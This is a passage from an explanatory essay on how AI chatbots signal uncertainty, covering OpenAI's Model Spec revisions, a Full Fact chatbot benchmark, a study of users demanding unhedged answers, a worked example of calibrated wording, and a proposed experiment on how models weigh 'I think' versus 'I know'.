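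The section also ranks the possible outcomes in the order Fein and colleagues proposed for reward models, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one, but with "no answer" in the middle. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because its answer could turn out to be right or wrong. The confidence needed to say "I know" depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. The invented scoring scheme for "I think" and "I know" follows the same order, and under it "I know" scores higher on average when confidence is above 87.5%. If a wrong "I know" lost 10 points instead of 4, the order would be the same but the threshold would rise to 95%.

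OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. In August 2026, according to its release notes, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. The larger revision came on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the guidance is now organised around five values and that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the honesty and transparency value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

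The same revision removes most of the detailed style guidance and lets style follow people's preferences. The older wording on hedges therefore describes OpenAI's approach in 2025 and may not reflect its current rules. Hedging is hard to classify under the new arrangement because it involves both style and honesty. A user's taste for confident prose should affect whether the model writes "I think" or "I believe", but not whether it discloses a doubt that would change the user's decision.

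Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He also contrasted the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A rule can specify which phrase goes with a leading guess, while an approach based on character relies more on the model's disposition not to mislead anyone and so leaves more of the wording to its judgement.

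Neither kind of document shows how models behave in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Caveats that chatbots leave out

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test chatbots independently. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark, it asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its team marked by hand repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on factuality, transparency (including whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

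Many of the chatbots' answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave one nation's rules as if they applied across the UK, even though the rules differ between its four nations.

When a claim is true only in a certain place or at a certain time, the reader needs "in England" or "as of April" rather than "I think", because those phrases limit the claim without expressing doubt about it. Checking whether a model answers consistently may not catch a missing limit, since a model that learned a rule from pages about England could give the same answer twenty times in a row. In an example from the October 2025 Spec, the model looks up the population of Paraguay and gives the figure with its date. Searching first is often better than hedging, because it can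 remove the doubt instead of passing it on to the user.

### Demanding a straight answer

Users can also get a model to hedge less. A high-school student measured this in *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), using 50 subjective questions, such as whether remote work is better than office work, and 50 objective ones, such as who wrote *Hamlet*. Three small models (GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered each question once under each of three prompts, producing 900 replies. GPT-4o mini then scored the hedging from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

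| Prompt | Subjective questions | Objective questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question, with an invitation to add caveats | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Question only | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Question, with a demand for a straight answer and "no qualifiers" | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The headline drop, from 2.38 to 0.43, compares a prompt that asked for caveats with one that banned them. Relative to the plain question, banning caveats lowered the score by 1.16 points, about 60% of the total drop but still a large effect. In a sample of 100 replies, a human rater gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o mini on 67% and was within one point on 92%, which is close enough agreement for a difference of this size.

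The study measured how the replies sounded, not whether they were right. Its objective questions were also so easy that the replies had almost no hedging to remove. It didn't test hard factual questions, where a demand for no qualifiers is more worrying because it might remove a warning the user needs. For subjective questions, less hedging may be an improvement. Someone who asks for the best first programming language probably wants to hear "Python", not that it depends on their goals.

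In several replies, Gemini explained why it would not follow the instruction. Only one of the 900 replies followed the instruction and then included criticism of having done so. When asked whether it is ethical to eat meat, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then added that it had left out the qualifiers because the user asked it to, and that this was misleading.

In the October 2025 Spec, the section on uncertainty is a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction, which a user can override without mentioning it. The rule against misleading people is stronger, and only an explicit instruction can override it. A user's instruction to write "no maybes" is fairly explicit, but most people who write it want a shorter answer and don't want to be misled. A model can usually satisfy them by keeping only the hedge that would change what they do.

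### A fact, an inference and a guess in one answer

Suppose a user is putting together a family history and uploads an undated photograph of her grandmother. Behind her are a cinema poster for *Casablanca* and a blurred double-decker bus. The user asks when and where someone took it. A good reply might be:

> *Casablanca* premiered in New York in November 1942. Your photo is probably from 1943 or soon after, since cinemas mostly put up posters for films they're showing, although the film returned to cinemas later. My best guess is that the city is London, because of the bus, but plenty of other British cities had double-deckers. If you can read the cinema's name, that could settle it.

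| Claim | Model's confidence | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The film premiered in November 1942 | Close to 100% | Plain statement |
| The photo dates from 1943 or soon after | 80% | "Probably", with the reason and the main way it could be wrong |
| The city is London | 30% | "My best guess", with the weak evidence and a way to check |

The premiere needs no marker, and adding "I'm certain" would make a reader wonder whether someone had disputed it. The model hedges the date and gives a reason, so the user can correct the inference if she has other information, such as that her grandmother emigrated in 1950. "It is unlikely to be London" would match 30% confidence, but it wouldn't tell someone who asked for a candidate that London is the best one.

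Without hedges, the reply would be "*Casablanca* premiered in November 1942, and the photo shows London in 1943", and the user might write "London, 1943" under the picture. If the reply put "I think" in front of all three claims, she couldn't tell which were doubtful. If readers take "I think" to mean a confidence of 0.6, both replies get a faithful generation score of 0.70, although the first hedges too little and the second too much.

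Percentages would also separate the three claims, and an archive cataloguing thousands of photographs might prefer them because it could sort by them. For one family album, "30% London" is harder to use than "my best guess". If the user had asked for just a year and a city, the model could keep both warnings in fewer words than any of the other versions by writing "Probably 1943. London is a guess."

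### A test that crosses truth, marker and speaker

Most existing experiments vary one or two things at a time. KaBLE, for example, varies whether a claim is true and who believes it, while the studies of persuasion mostly use false claims. A fuller test would cross three factors:

- **Truth:** the claim is true or false.
- **Marker:** the speaker says "I think that p", "I know that p" or just "p".
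- **Speaker:** the words come from the user, from a friend called Mary whom the user quotes, or from an earlier reply that the researchers have written for the model.

That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of each item, or 3,600 prompts for 200 items. Half the items should be facts on which the model's repeated answers agree, and half should be facts on which they vary. After each prompt, the researchers would ask in separate conversations whether p is true, whether the speaker believes p, and whether the speaker knows p, which would give 10,800 replies.

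Quoting the speaker solves a problem with KaBLE's "I know" questions. "Mary knows that p" can't be true if p is false, but "Mary said, 'I know that p'" can be true, so the question of whether she knew has a clear answer. Some belief questions should name an answer other than the speaker's, so that a model can't score well by always saying yes.

| Comparison | Question to the model | What a difference would reveal |
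| --- | --- | --- |
| True against false claims | Does the speaker believe p? | The model is checking the fact instead of reporting the belief |
| "I think" against "I know" | Is p true? | The marker affects how much weight the model gives the claim |
| The user against Mary | Is p true? | The model treats the user's claims differently, by deferring to them or by correcting them more readily |
| The user against the model's own earlier reply | Is p true? | The model favours or distrusts its own words |
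| "I think" against "I know", for true claims | Does the speaker know p? | The model treats "I know" as better evidence of knowledge |

When a claim is false, the model should answer no to the last question whether the speaker said "I think" or "I know". A model that answers yes more often after "I know" is relying on the speaker's stated confidence.

The comparisons are more informative in combination. Suppose a model accepts more false claims after "I know" than after "I think". If this happens only when the user is the speaker, the model is probably deferring to the user. If it happens just as much when Mary is the speaker, the model is more likely to be using the marker as evidence. In that case, the effect should be large for items the model answers inconsistently and close to zero for facts it always gets right. If the effect is equal for both, the model responds to the marker but doesn't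 weigh it against its own knowledge.

This design can't show whether a model learns how reliable a particular speaker's words are, because claims marked "I know" are no more likely to be true than claims marked "I think". An extra condition could test this by giving Mary a track record. In some conversations, her "I know" would turn out right in nine of ten earlier exchanges, and in others, in five of ten. A model that learns how reliable she is should trust her next "I know" much more when she has been right nine times.
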